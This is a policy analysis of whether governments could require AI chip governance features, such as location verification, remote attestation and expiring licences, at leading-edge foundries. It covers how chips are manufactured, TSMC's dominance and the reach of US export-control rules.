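# Leading-edge chip foundries as the place to mandate governance features in AI chips

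## From chip design to finished product, and the governance features proposed for it

An AI chip is a processor for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design these chips, working out what each chip should do and how its circuits fit together. They then order the chips from a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. One foundry, Taiwan's TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips. In US export rules, the designer is the "IC designer" and the foundry is the "front-end fabricator".

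Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Researchers and some legislators now want chips to carry governance features, which would let an outside party check or enforce rules about where a chip is, who owns it or what it does. Because one company's factories make nearly every advanced AI chip, the foundry is an obvious place for a government to require such features. How much a government could achieve there depends on which parts of a finished chip the foundry makes and which parts other companies add.

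### How an AI chip gets made

Engineers at the designer first describe a chip's logic in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits, and license ready-made blocks such as memory interfaces from other firms. Design software turns the description into a list of logic gates and wires, and then into a layout that gives every gate a place on the die, the piece of silicon that will carry the circuit. To make the layout, the designer needs a design kit from the foundry. Each node, or generation of manufacturing process, has its own kit, with rules for how narrow and how close together the lines may be and models of how the transistors behave. The foundry shares the kit under a confidentiality agreement, so the first information to pass between the two companies goes from foundry to designer, before any chip exists.

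At tape-out, the designer sends the foundry a layout file, usually in GDSII or OASIS format, which contains the shapes on every layer of the chip and very little else. The source code, which would show an engineer that a certain block checks a signature, normally stays with the designer. It is hard to determine how much of a block's function a foundry could work out from the shapes.

The foundry or a specialist mask shop uses the layout file to make the masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern of one layer. A lithography machine projects these patterns onto silicon. A chip on a leading node needs dozens of masks, and the set costs millions of dollars. The masks stay at the foundry. Once they are made, the designer can add a feature to the circuits only by redrawing the affected layers, paying for new masks and waiting for new chips.

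Foundries make chips on wafers, which are silicon discs 300 millimetres across. Each wafer has room for roughly sixty dies of about 800 square millimetres, the size of the largest AI processors. A wafer spends about three months in the factory and goes through many hundreds of steps of coating, exposure and etching. The foundry holds the chips throughout, while the designer receives progress reports and data on defects.

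The foundry or a test contractor then tests the wafers. A machine lowers fine probes onto each die and runs test patterns supplied by the designer, who gets back a map of good and bad dies. Large dies often have a few faulty blocks, and the tester can blow tiny fuses on the die to switch those blocks off, so the designer can still sell the part in a version with fewer working cores. This is usually the first step in which dies on the same wafer are treated differently.

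The good dies go on to packaging, where the processor is placed beside stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), on a shared base that contains fine wiring. The memory comes from other manufacturers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC packages many AI chips in its own plants, while others go to a packaging company, which US rules call an OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test". Whoever packages the chip holds the dies, the memory and the finished product, and gets assembly drawings and a test programme from the designer, but does not need the circuit description.

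Manufacture and testing also include provisioning, the writing of keys, identities and settings into each chip. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, according to the company's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a private signing key sits in fuses from the time of manufacture, where no software or firmware can read it. Nvidia's manuals for its networking products give more of the procedure. In switch trays, according to Nvidia (2026), a root certificate authority certifies an intermediate authority at headquarters, which certifies separate authorities for each manufacturing facility, and these certify the devices. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a similar split for the ConnectX-9 network card. The three upper certificates come inside the device's software image, and the one below them is written into write-protected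 memory during manufacture. In these networking products, the designer controls who may issue an identity, wherever the physical writing happens, though Nvidia's AI processors may follow a somewhat different procedure. The Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes data-centre hardware specifications, uses the term "PKI owner" for the party that holds the root key and issues device certificates under it.

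The chip is then installed in a server and sold, and it may be resold several times. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's products reach customers. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia, and some buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. Others buy through a few large distributors, which also supply many small resellers around the world. Less information about the chip is available after each sale. Once a distributor or reseller has sold a chip, Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for what happens to it unless they had "knowledge" of a plan to divert it. The foreign reseller is also liable under US law, but collecting evidence from its books may require a foreign government's help.

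### The proposed governance features

Governance features are meant to address the weakness at the end of that chain. In October 2026 US authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, note that in this and similar cases investigators pieced the route together from shipping and payment records months or years later.

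Every feature on offer combines circuits, code and secret numbers, which enter the chip at different moments. The circuits, or silicon, come from the masks. Firmware is the low-level code that a chip loads when it starts. The designer writes and signs it, and can replace it by an update long after the sale. Keys and identities arrive at provisioning, one set for each chip, and they cannot come from the masks, because the masks print the same pattern on every die. (There is a partial exception in circuits that derive an identity from tiny random differences between dies.)

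Location verification lets an outside party check roughly where a chip is. In the usual version, a server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a short message, the chip signs a reply with its private key, and the landmark measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 kilometres of fibre between the chip and the landmark. A signed reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 kilometres of the landmark, and measurements from a few landmarks can together show that the chip is outside a particular country.

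An owner gains little by delaying the replies, since a regulator can treat a chip that might be in a forbidden place as if it were there. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) worry more that an owner might make replies arrive too fast by renting private fibre that avoids the detours of the public internet. An owner who can read the private key can cheat more easily by loading it onto another chip in an approved country, which then replies instead. The method also can't locate chips while they are in boxes or warehouses. Avellar and Grunewald report a working prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip and say that Nvidia is developing its own version. In December 2026, in the week Congress questioned its chief executive, Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology, according to The Standard's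 *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

Remote attestation lets a chip prove its identity and the state of its software to a remote verifier. As the chip starts, a small protected circuit called the hardware root of trust records a fingerprint of each piece of firmware that loads, then signs the list with the device key. The verifier compares the fingerprints with reference values that the designer publishes. Customers already use attestation to check Nvidia's data-centre chips before sending them confidential data. Attestation alone does not show where a chip is, however. Chips in Shenzhen and Dallas with the same firmware produce equally valid reports, and only a timing measurement can tell them apart.

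An operating licence that expires makes a chip's performance depend on renewed permission. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into three parts. A licence, which is a signed message, allows a set amount of work, a meter counts the work (possibly in clock cycles), and a throttle slows or stops the chip once the allowance runs out. Most of the design effort goes into preventing forgery and reuse. The chip checks the signature against the licence provider's public key, stored in memory that nobody can alter. It rejects any licence that names a different chip or has a serial number lower than the last one it used. Intel already sells access to some processor functions in a comparable way. The think tank Center for a New American Security favours such licences in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) but says it does not advocate a power to switch chips off at will.

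Rajaraman and colleagues combine licensing with location checks. A chip that passes a check receives a short lease to compute. It stops when the lease runs out and resumes after it next passes a check. They chose leases because an earlier proposal destroyed the chip's key after one failed check, and about one in a thousand checks fails even when the chip is honest. A chip is treated as suspect only after nine failures in its last thousand checks. If failures are independent, an honest chip would reach that number in about one in a million such windows. The results come from simulations of a single chip on an otherwise idle radio cell, so the design is still some way from being a product.

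Tamper resistance protects the other features from the chip's owner, who may have unlimited time to work on the chip in a laboratory. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier report from the same think tank, CNAS, distinguishes tamper-evident hardware, on which an attack leaves a permanent mark that an inspector can find, from tamper-proof hardware, which is meant to withstand the attack. Tamper-evident hardware is cheaper but is useful only if someone inspects it.

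| Feature | Silicon (from the masks) | Firmware | Provisioned keys and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Signing circuit and protected key storage | Code that answers the landmark | Private key for each chip |
| Remote attestation | Root of trust that records and signs | Start-up code that fingerprints the next piece of code | Device key and its certificate |
| Expiring operating licence | Meter, throttle and unalterable memory | Renewal routine; in early versions also the licence check | Device number; the provider's public key, unless the masks carry it |
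| Tamper resistance | Sensors and defences against induced faults, sometimes with an enclosure that goes on at packaging | Refusal of unsigned or outdated code | Settings that close test and debugging access |

A foundry makes the parts in the first column. Even if it delivered a wafer with every required circuit in place, the chip would have no working location check until the designer had written the firmware and installed the keys. Some of the hardware is also not made with the processor's masks. In the design by Rajaraman and colleagues, the radio, the cryptographic engine and the lock that stops the processor sit in the same package as the processor, so packaging matters as much as the wafer.

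How much new silicon the features need is disputed, and depends on which attacker they must resist. Avellar and Grunewald treat location verification as mainly a firmware job. They put development at under $1 million and a network of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, although each chip also needs a secret key in safe storage. Much of the groundwork exists. Nvidia has authenticated the firmware on its data-centre chips since the V100, and later generations added firmware revocation, countermeasures against induced faults and an on-die root of trust. But commercial security features mostly protect a customer's data from outsiders, whereas governance features must resist tampering by the customer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges the H100's protection against a return to old firmware probably too weak, so new chips could be necessary.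 *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says a verifier can rely on security features only if they are present, unusually secure and used in particular ways. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden their chips sufficiently.

A firmware update may therefore be enough against an owner who has modest skills and fears discovery, and it does not require the foundry's involvement. Defending against a state laboratory with smuggled chips requires protections built into the hardware before the chip leaves the production line. A mandate at the foundry would add much only for features of that kind.

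### Controlling customers and controlling features

A government can use the foundry as a control point by deciding whose chips it may make or by requiring governance features in those chips, but only the first approach is law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricts whose chips foundries may make. Its due diligence rule of January 2025 makes foundries presume that advanced chips fall under the controls. A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightened the requirements for foundries and packaging companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the designer counts as "approved" or "authorized", according to the law firm Holland & Knight's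 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Because the test is who designed the chip, an approved designer may order one with no governance features.

The other way is to decide what the chips must contain and have the foundry refuse designs that lack it. This is still only a proposal, and even the better-known ideas for governance features are mostly aimed at someone other than the foundry. CNAS noted in January 2024 that a small number of allied countries host the whole supply chain for the most advanced AI chips, so few governments would have to agree for all such chips to carry the mechanisms. But its recommendations rely on a federal working group and on export privileges for designers that add the features.

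The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, comes closer to a mandate. Its requirement applies to chips that leave the United States or move between and within foreign countries. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee text of March 2026, which accepts "a software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" and gives periodic audits as an example of a physical mechanism. If the Commerce Department chose audits, the bill would require no change to the wafer. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

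Controlling features would also require different work from a foundry than controlling customers does. To control customers, a foundry needs to know who placed the order and who owns or backs that company, which it can check using contracts, ownership records and government lists. To control features, it would have to find a particular function in a file of geometric shapes, then rely on the designer for the firmware and keys that make the function work.

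## How few companies can make advanced AI chips

The case for regulating AI chips at the foundry depends on there being few foundries that can make them. If there were dozens, a chip designer that disliked a required feature would take its order elsewhere. Only three companies outside China make chips for other firms at the newest nodes: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

### What the market shares measure

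Published figures for TSMC's share range from under three quarters to nearly all, and people often quote them as if they were comparable, though they measure different things. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives shares of all foundry revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC had 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC 5.4%. The total includes laptop power-management chips and display drivers, which many companies can make on old processes, so the 72.5% figure understates TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing.

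The ranking also leaves out Intel. Intel's foundry division had revenue of $6.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twice that of Samsung's foundry a quarter earlier. But most of what Intel's foundry makes is still Intel's own processors, and Intel (2026) subtracts $6.3 billion from the group's total for sales between its own divisions.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, assumes that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of world capacity at the newest nodes (5 nm and below), with 90% as its central case. Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases this modelling assumption on analysts' usual figure of roughly 90%, which may include the older 7 nm node.

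A rough comparison of revenue suggests the assumption is reasonable, at least for chips that foundries make for outside customers. By Epoch AI's figures, TSMC earned about $18 billion from 3 nm and 5 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. Samsung's whole foundry business, including old nodes, earned $3.26 billion two quarters later. Even if all of that had come from the newest nodes, Samsung would have had only about 15% of the two companies' combined total.

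For AI chips alone, the share is higher still. *TSMC* (2025), a June 2025 opinion article in Semiconductor Engineering, puts the company's share of the logic chips in AI data centres at "essentially 100%". The article lists customers but does not count chips, and there are small exceptions. For example, GlobalFoundries made the start-up Groq's first AI chip on a much older 14 nm process.

Jason Grebe, a senior vice president at Intel, told a congressional hearing in April 2026 that Taiwan has more than 90% of advanced logic production, according to S&P Global (2026). Taiwan's share could fall while TSMC's stays the same, because TSMC wants to make about a third of its output at 2 nm and the following node in the United States, as Semiconductor Engineering reports. Taiwan's share matters to anyone worried about a blockade, but TSMC's share matters more for a feature mandate, because TSMC would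 have to carry out the rule in both Arizona and Taiwan.

### Who makes the main AI chips of 2026

The table lists the main accelerators, which are processors built for AI work. Epoch AI's data cover the chips that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold in 2024 and 2025. The nodes for Rubin, Trainium3, Maia 200 and MTIA are those their designers have announced, and the entries for OpenAI and Tesla come from press reports.

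| Designer | Chip | Foundry | Node | Packager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Blackwell (B200, B300) | TSMC | 4 nm | TSMC |
| Nvidia | Rubin | TSMC | 3 nm | TSMC |
| AMD | Instinct MI350X, MI355X | TSMC | 3 nm | TSMC |
| Google, with Broadcom | TPU v7 | TSMC | 3 nm or 5 nm generation | TSMC |
| Amazon | Trainium2, Trainium3 | TSMC | 5 nm, 3 nm | TSMC |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | TSMC | 3 nm | TSMC |
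| Meta | MTIA, second generation | TSMC | 5 nm | Ordinary package without HBM |
| OpenAI, with Broadcom | In-house accelerator | TSMC | 3 nm | Unconfirmed |
| Tesla | AI5, AI6 | Samsung; also TSMC for AI5 | 2 nm at Samsung | Unconfirmed |

TSMC sells a "4 nm" process but counts it within its 5 nm generation, as heise online's *TSMC achieves record revenue and doesn't believe in a bursting AI bubble* explains, so Blackwell appears under 5 nm in TSMC's accounts. The table lists Broadcom as a partner because it turns other companies' designs into manufacturable chips and deals with the foundry for them. A rule aimed at "the designer" would have to specify whether it means Broadcom or its customer.

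Tesla is the only designer in the table that relies on Samsung, and its chips are largely for cars and robots. A government that could impose rules on TSMC would cover almost all current production of chips for AI data centres.

### What Samsung and Intel have won

That could change if Samsung and Intel attract outside customers to their newest nodes. Both have announced some, but mostly for chips that don't exist yet.

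Samsung has one large contract with a public price. In July 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of AI chips from Samsung's first plant in Taylor, Texas, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD, Nvidia Could Join Tesla On Samsung’s Texas Chip Plant Customer List*. *퀄컴 놓쳤는데 테일러는 찼다…삼성 2나노, AI칩이 채운다* (조, 2026), from the Korean news agency Newspim, reports that customers have in effect booked all of that plant's 2 nm capacity before it opens. Besides Tesla's AI5 and AI6, it mentions communications chips from Broadcom and AI chips connected with the British design firm Arm. Samsung itself was less specific in July 2026, when it told investors that it had won 2 nm projects from large cloud companies and AI customers and had started design work on them.

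Headlines about Samsung tend to overstate the contracts it has won. TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (June 2026) listed Nvidia, Tesla and Qualcomm as new Samsung clients. The Nikkei Asia report it drew on described orders from, or talks with, a group that included Google, Nvidia, Tesla and AMD. Qualcomm has since chosen TSMC's 2 nm process for both of its 2026 flagship phone processors.

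The reported orders from AMD and Nvidia for Samsung's second Taylor plant are for base dies, not for either company's processors. A base die is the bottom layer of an HBM stack and manages the flow of data through the memory. Production would start only in 2030, and Nvidia may not even have its base dies made there. DonanımHaber's *AMD'den Samsung'a büyük sipariş* relays a Korean report that Nvidia has asked the memory makers to have TSMC produce the base dies for Nvidia's own new memory standard.

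Intel's newest process in production is 18A, which it places in the 2 nm class. On 18 November 2026, its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference that Intel had just signed the first outside customer for 18A. Intel later said the customer would use 18A-P, a refined version that entered early, low-volume production in June. According to ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026), Intel has neither named the customer nor disclosed the deal in a regulatory filing.

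Microsoft is one candidate to have Intel make its AI chips. It agreed in early 2024 to use Intel's foundry (Redmond Channel Partner, *Intel to Manufacture AI Semiconductors for Microsoft*, 2024). In October 2025 the trade press reported that Intel would make a Maia AI chip for Microsoft on its 18A process, which Intel neither confirmed nor denied. Microsoft then had TSMC make Maia 200.

The known customer for Intel's following node, 14A, is Tesla, which wants custom chips for Terafab, a planned complex in Austin. Tan confirmed the partnership on an earnings call, according to *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel's Foundry Business* (Mujtaba, 2026). In October the 14A design kit had reached version 0.9, according to Hardwareluxx's *Das Datacenter-Geschäft als Retter* (2026). For 18A, Intel said that version 1.0 of the kit let customers begin their final production designs. If 14A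 follows the same path, Tesla can't have a final 14A design yet. Other customers may follow, since Intel's finance chief said in September that talks about 14A had moved on to how much capacity Intel could offer, according to *Intel signals external customer wins for 14A foundry process* (van Gerven, 2026).

A shortage of TSMC wafers explains much of this activity. Demand for TSMC's 3 nm wafers may exceed supply by about 600,000 wafers in 2026, according to industry estimates in *Samsung может получить контракты на производство 2-нанометровых процессоров Amazon Graviton 6* (2026), a Russian trade report. Epoch AI's estimates imply that TSMC shipped nearly 1.3 million such wafers in 2025, so the gap equals almost half of that year's output. Designers who cannot get enough wafers from TSMC have a reason to pay for a second supplier. A mandate that bound only TSMC would give them another reason,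 so the mandate would have to cover Samsung and Intel from the start.

### Why so few companies can do it

Money is the most visible barrier. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Samsung's foundry earns about $13 billion a year in revenue at its second-quarter rate, roughly a fifth of TSMC's planned spending. Intel sold $23 billion of new shares in 2026 to support its growth, and its foundry division still lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter. Building a plant also takes years. Samsung already has a 2 nm process for its second Taylor plant, but it plans to begin construction in late 2026, install equipment in 2029 and start production in 2030.

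A company with enough money to build a chip factory must still achieve a good yield, which is the share of dies on a wafer that work. A new process usually starts with a poor yield, and large dies are the most likely to fail. In the simplest model, defects land on the wafer at random. If 90% of dies of 100 square millimetres have no defects, an AI processor die of 800 square millimetres, with eight times the area, has a 43% chance of having none (0.9 to the eighth power). If the small die yields only 60%, the large one yields less than 2%. Real yields are better because defects cluster and designers can switch off faulty blocks, but a process that is good enough for phone chips may still be unusable for AI processors.

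Korean and Taiwanese reports put Samsung's 2 nm yield near 60%, and Tan puts Intel's 18A at about 70%. Neither figure comes with a die size, so they can't be used to compare the two companies or estimate the yield of an Nvidia-sized chip.

Foundries improve yield by running many wafers and tracing the cause of each fault, so the company with the most orders learns fastest. Epoch AI estimates that Apple probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3 nm family in 2025 than Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together. TSMC therefore learns much from making small phone and laptop chips, which benefits designers of large AI chips. Samsung and Intel learn by making their own products. Intel's Panther Lake processor and Samsung's Exynos 2600 reached the market in early 2026, before any device with a TSMC 2 nm chip, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Reaching the market first did not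 win them the large AI designers as customers. A newcomer such as Japan's Rapidus, which has aimed to start mass production at 2 nm in 2027, has no chips of its own to practise on and must persuade customers to accept its early yields.

Chip designers also find it hard to switch foundries. They can reuse the description of a chip's logic, but nearly all the later design work depends on the first foundry's design kit. The designer has to redo the layout with the new foundry's transistors and spacing rules, recheck the timing of every signal and pay for a new set of masks. It also needs versions of its licensed blocks, such as the HBM interface, that work on the new process.

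*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts the cost of designing a leading AI chip at over $500 million at 5 nm and cites projections above $700 million at 3 nm and below. It adds that major changes to design and manufacturing usually take two to three years. Moving an existing chip should cost less than designing one from scratch, but probably still a large part of that sum.

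Amazon and Google are considering Samsung as an additional supplier for Graviton 6 and Axion 3, the 2 nm server processors they plan for the second half of 2027. These are general-purpose processors, which are easier to move between foundries than the largest AI chips. Samsung is already adapting its process for such chips with the design-software company Cadence, whose tools Amazon's chip division uses. But according to the Russian report's forecast, full orders will reach Samsung only in 2028, and TSMC will make most of the first batches. A designer trying to avoid a rule at TSMC would face a similar wait, and the new foundry would be in South Korea or the United States, whose governments could adopt the same rule.

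### Packaging, the other stage that TSMC dominates

Most AI chips need a second scarce process, advanced packaging, after the wafer is finished. TSMC's version, CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), connects the processor dies and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through a thin sheet of silicon wiring. Virtually all high-end AI accelerators use CoWoS, according to Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Components* says TSMC essentially controls the capacity.

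TSMC has expanded that capacity quickly. Analysts estimated it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and expected 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. In early 2025 the four largest AI designers used almost all of it. Their share then fell to about 85% as new lines opened, and the tightest shortage moved to HBM.

In 2025, AI chips from the same four designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity but only around 10% of its advanced wafer capacity. Nearly everything on the CoWoS lines is an AI chip, whereas on the wafer lines a regulator would have to pick AI chips out from many more phone and laptop processors. The gap may be closing. The Russian trade report cites an estimate that Nvidia alone could take 55% to 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output, which, if correct, would be a very large shift from Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

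TSMC's dominance is easier to reduce in packaging than in wafers. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges set into the base instead of one large sheet of silicon wiring. On the day of Tan's remark about 18A, Intel named Microsoft as the first public customer for EMIB, for chips used in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wccftech's *Intel’s 18A-P Pulls in Apple’s Next M Chips* reports that Google will use EMIB for a coming TPU, though neither Google nor Intel had confirmed it. Intel also runs a packaging plant in New Mexico.

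If such orders grow, one company will make an AI chip's dies and another will assemble the chip. A mandate that relied on both stages would then need checks at both companies and a way to match each finished package to its dies.

### Is the foundry really the narrowest point?

Some stages of the supply chain have even fewer firms than chip manufacturing, but what each firm holds also matters for a feature mandate. The table shows the number of firms at each stage and what they hold.

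| Stage | Firms | What they hold of a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the newest nodes | One, ASML of the Netherlands | Nothing |
| Chip-design software | Three main firms: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens | Normally nothing; designers run the software themselves |
| Wafer manufacture at 5 nm and below | Three open to outside customers; TSMC has about 90% | The full layout and every die |
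| Advanced packaging | TSMC for nearly all AI chips, Intel a distant second | Dies, memory and assembly drawings |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | The memory stacks |
| Chip design | Four dominant firms and many smaller ones | Source code, layout, firmware and root keys |
| Data-centre operation | Hundreds at least | Finished chips |

ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which TSMC, Samsung and Intel all use at their newest nodes. The foundry loads the masks and runs the machine, so ASML never needs to see what is being printed. A government can use ASML to decide who may own a leading-edge factory, as the Netherlands does by blocking sales of these machines to China, but not to check whether a particular AI chip has a protected key store.

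Design software makers are a less obvious place to enforce a mandate, but almost every advanced chip passes through their programs in a form much easier to read than a layout file. In principle, a program could check for a required block before producing the final layout. However, the check would run on the designer's own computers, where the designer could try to bypass it.

Many companies design AI chips. Epoch AI closely follows four (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) and lists Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Groq, SambaNova, Huawei and Cambricon among those it leaves out. Its hardware database covers over 180 accelerators. By volume, though, design is also concentrated, and Nvidia alone used an estimated 58.5% of CoWoS capacity in 2025. The four companies Epoch AI follows are all American, so the US government can regulate them directly, and they already control the firmware and keys for their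 chips. For the great majority of AI chips, an order to these four would be a more direct way to get a working governance feature than an order to TSMC.

A mandate on foundries would also reach chips from new design companies. Anyone with enough money and engineers can start one, in any country, and a regulator may not know it exists until its chips are on sale. But the company still has to send its layout file to one of three foundries, and in practice it has only one choice if it wants its chips soon.

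## How US export law reaches foreign foundries, and how Huawei got round it

TSMC and Samsung have their headquarters and most of their factories outside the United States, so an American rule can bind them there only if American law has some connection to their work. It does because both companies make chips with American machines, and the US claims authority over the products of those machines. An American rule requiring certain features in chips would depend on the same claim. The US has already used this claim to cut Huawei off from TSMC, but Huawei still obtained perhaps three million AI processor dies from TSMC through another Chinese company.

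### From an American machine to a licence requirement

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, apply to items rather than to companies or places. Anyone of any nationality who ships an item "subject to" the regulations needs a licence wherever the regulations require one. Goods from the United States are always subject to them, including wafers from TSMC's plant in Arizona. Foreign goods are too if they contain more than a small share of controlled American parts. A die from Taiwan contains almost nothing American, so BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods made with American technology. This is a family of rules with a common structure, and the version for AI chips dates from October 2022.

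According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip can fall under the rule if it comes from a plant, or a "major component" of a plant, that is the direct product of certain American technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. The agency's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), defines a direct product as the immediate result of using the technology. If the American firm Lam Research builds an etching machine from American engineering data, the machine is a direct product of that data, even if Lam assembles it in Malaysia. Any wafer etched in it is then a product of a major component.

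One essential machine is enough to meet this condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the preamble to *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that advanced chips cannot be produced without American technology, software and tools, so in practice every leading-edge wafer from TSMC or Samsung meets it.

The product must also be controlled, which under the AI chip version of the rule means it falls in category 3A090 of the US control list, which covers powerful AI chips, or in a related category. The related categories include computers that contain these chips and the technology for producing the chips. A layout file that a Chinese company drew with American design software can therefore come under US law before any wafer exists.

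The third element is the destination. The 2024 text required "knowledge" that the chip was going to a country on certain US lists, including Country Group D:5, the arms-embargoed countries, which include China. It also covered deliveries anywhere in the world to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the scope to the whole world. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, and in November 2026 it repealed most of it. But it kept the worldwide scope of the direct product rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

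Whether a chip that meets all these conditions needs a licence depends on the country and the customer. Under the November 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence for the listed groups of countries, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. Sales to companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau need a licence wherever the company takes delivery. BIS may grant licences, and since January 2026 it has reviewed case by case applications to send China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 or weaker.

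Suppose a designer in Shenzhen orders a powerful AI chip from TSMC and asks for delivery in France. TSMC's American machines and the chip's performance bring the order under US law, and the designer's headquarters create the licence requirement, although the goods never enter China. If the designer were French, the chip would still be subject to US law, but its destination would not create a licence requirement. (The 2025 due diligence rule adds a separate presumption for foundries.)

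Under the 2024 text, the direct product rule did not cover a chip that TSMC made for a French designer and a French data centre. The rule's scope is now worldwide, so it covers that chip and gives BIS a basis for attaching conditions to it, such as a required governance feature. However, a court might not accept a condition about the chip's circuits.

### The rules written for named companies

BIS also has direct product rules for particular customers, which apply whatever the chip's performance. These rules cover companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign companies to which exporters may not send American goods without a licence. BIS added Huawei in 2019, but TSMC could still make Huawei's chips because they were foreign goods. In 2020 BIS wrote a direct product rule for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to it in mid-September. BIS reused the approach in 2022 against Chinese companies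 in advanced computing, as Learn Export Compliance's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* recounts. Footnotes in the Entity List show which rule applies to which company.

| Direct product rule | Products covered | Required link to a destination or customer |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | Chips in category 3A090 and related items | Any destination; the need for a licence depends on the country and the customer's headquarters |
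| Entity List, footnote 1 (Huawei and affiliates) | Any product of the plant, including unfinished wafers | The listed company is a party to the deal, or the item will go into something it makes, buys or orders |
| Entity List, footnote 4 (Chinese advanced computing companies) | Any product of the plant | The same as for footnote 1 |
| Supercomputer | Any product of the plant | The item will be used in a supercomputer in China or Macau, or in parts for one |

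The Huawei rule applies well beyond AI chips. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for selling Huawei, without a licence, about $72 million of motion sensors and software for phones, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). The shipments ran from September 2020 to September 2024, and BIS learned of them from Bosch.

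All the customer-based rules depend on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable as well as certainty. An agency may infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores facts available to it. A foundry therefore can't avoid liability by not asking an obvious question, though it may not be liable if a front company deceived it convincingly.

BIS inspectors have no legal powers in a Taiwanese factory, but BIS can fine a foreign company or bar it from receiving American goods. A foundry that lost American spare parts, software updates and maintenance would struggle to keep its newest lines running, so the threat of losing them is probably a stronger reason to comply than any fine.

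### How the thresholds work

Category 3A090.a covers the most powerful AI chips. The test depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of a matrix calculation, multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. The formula has a factor of 2 because chip companies usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. TPP therefore equals the advertised operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

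A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the total area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that are made with modern three-dimensional transistors. BIS added the density test in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise combine many small, fast chips that each stayed under the 4,800 limit. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are neither designed nor marketed for data centres.

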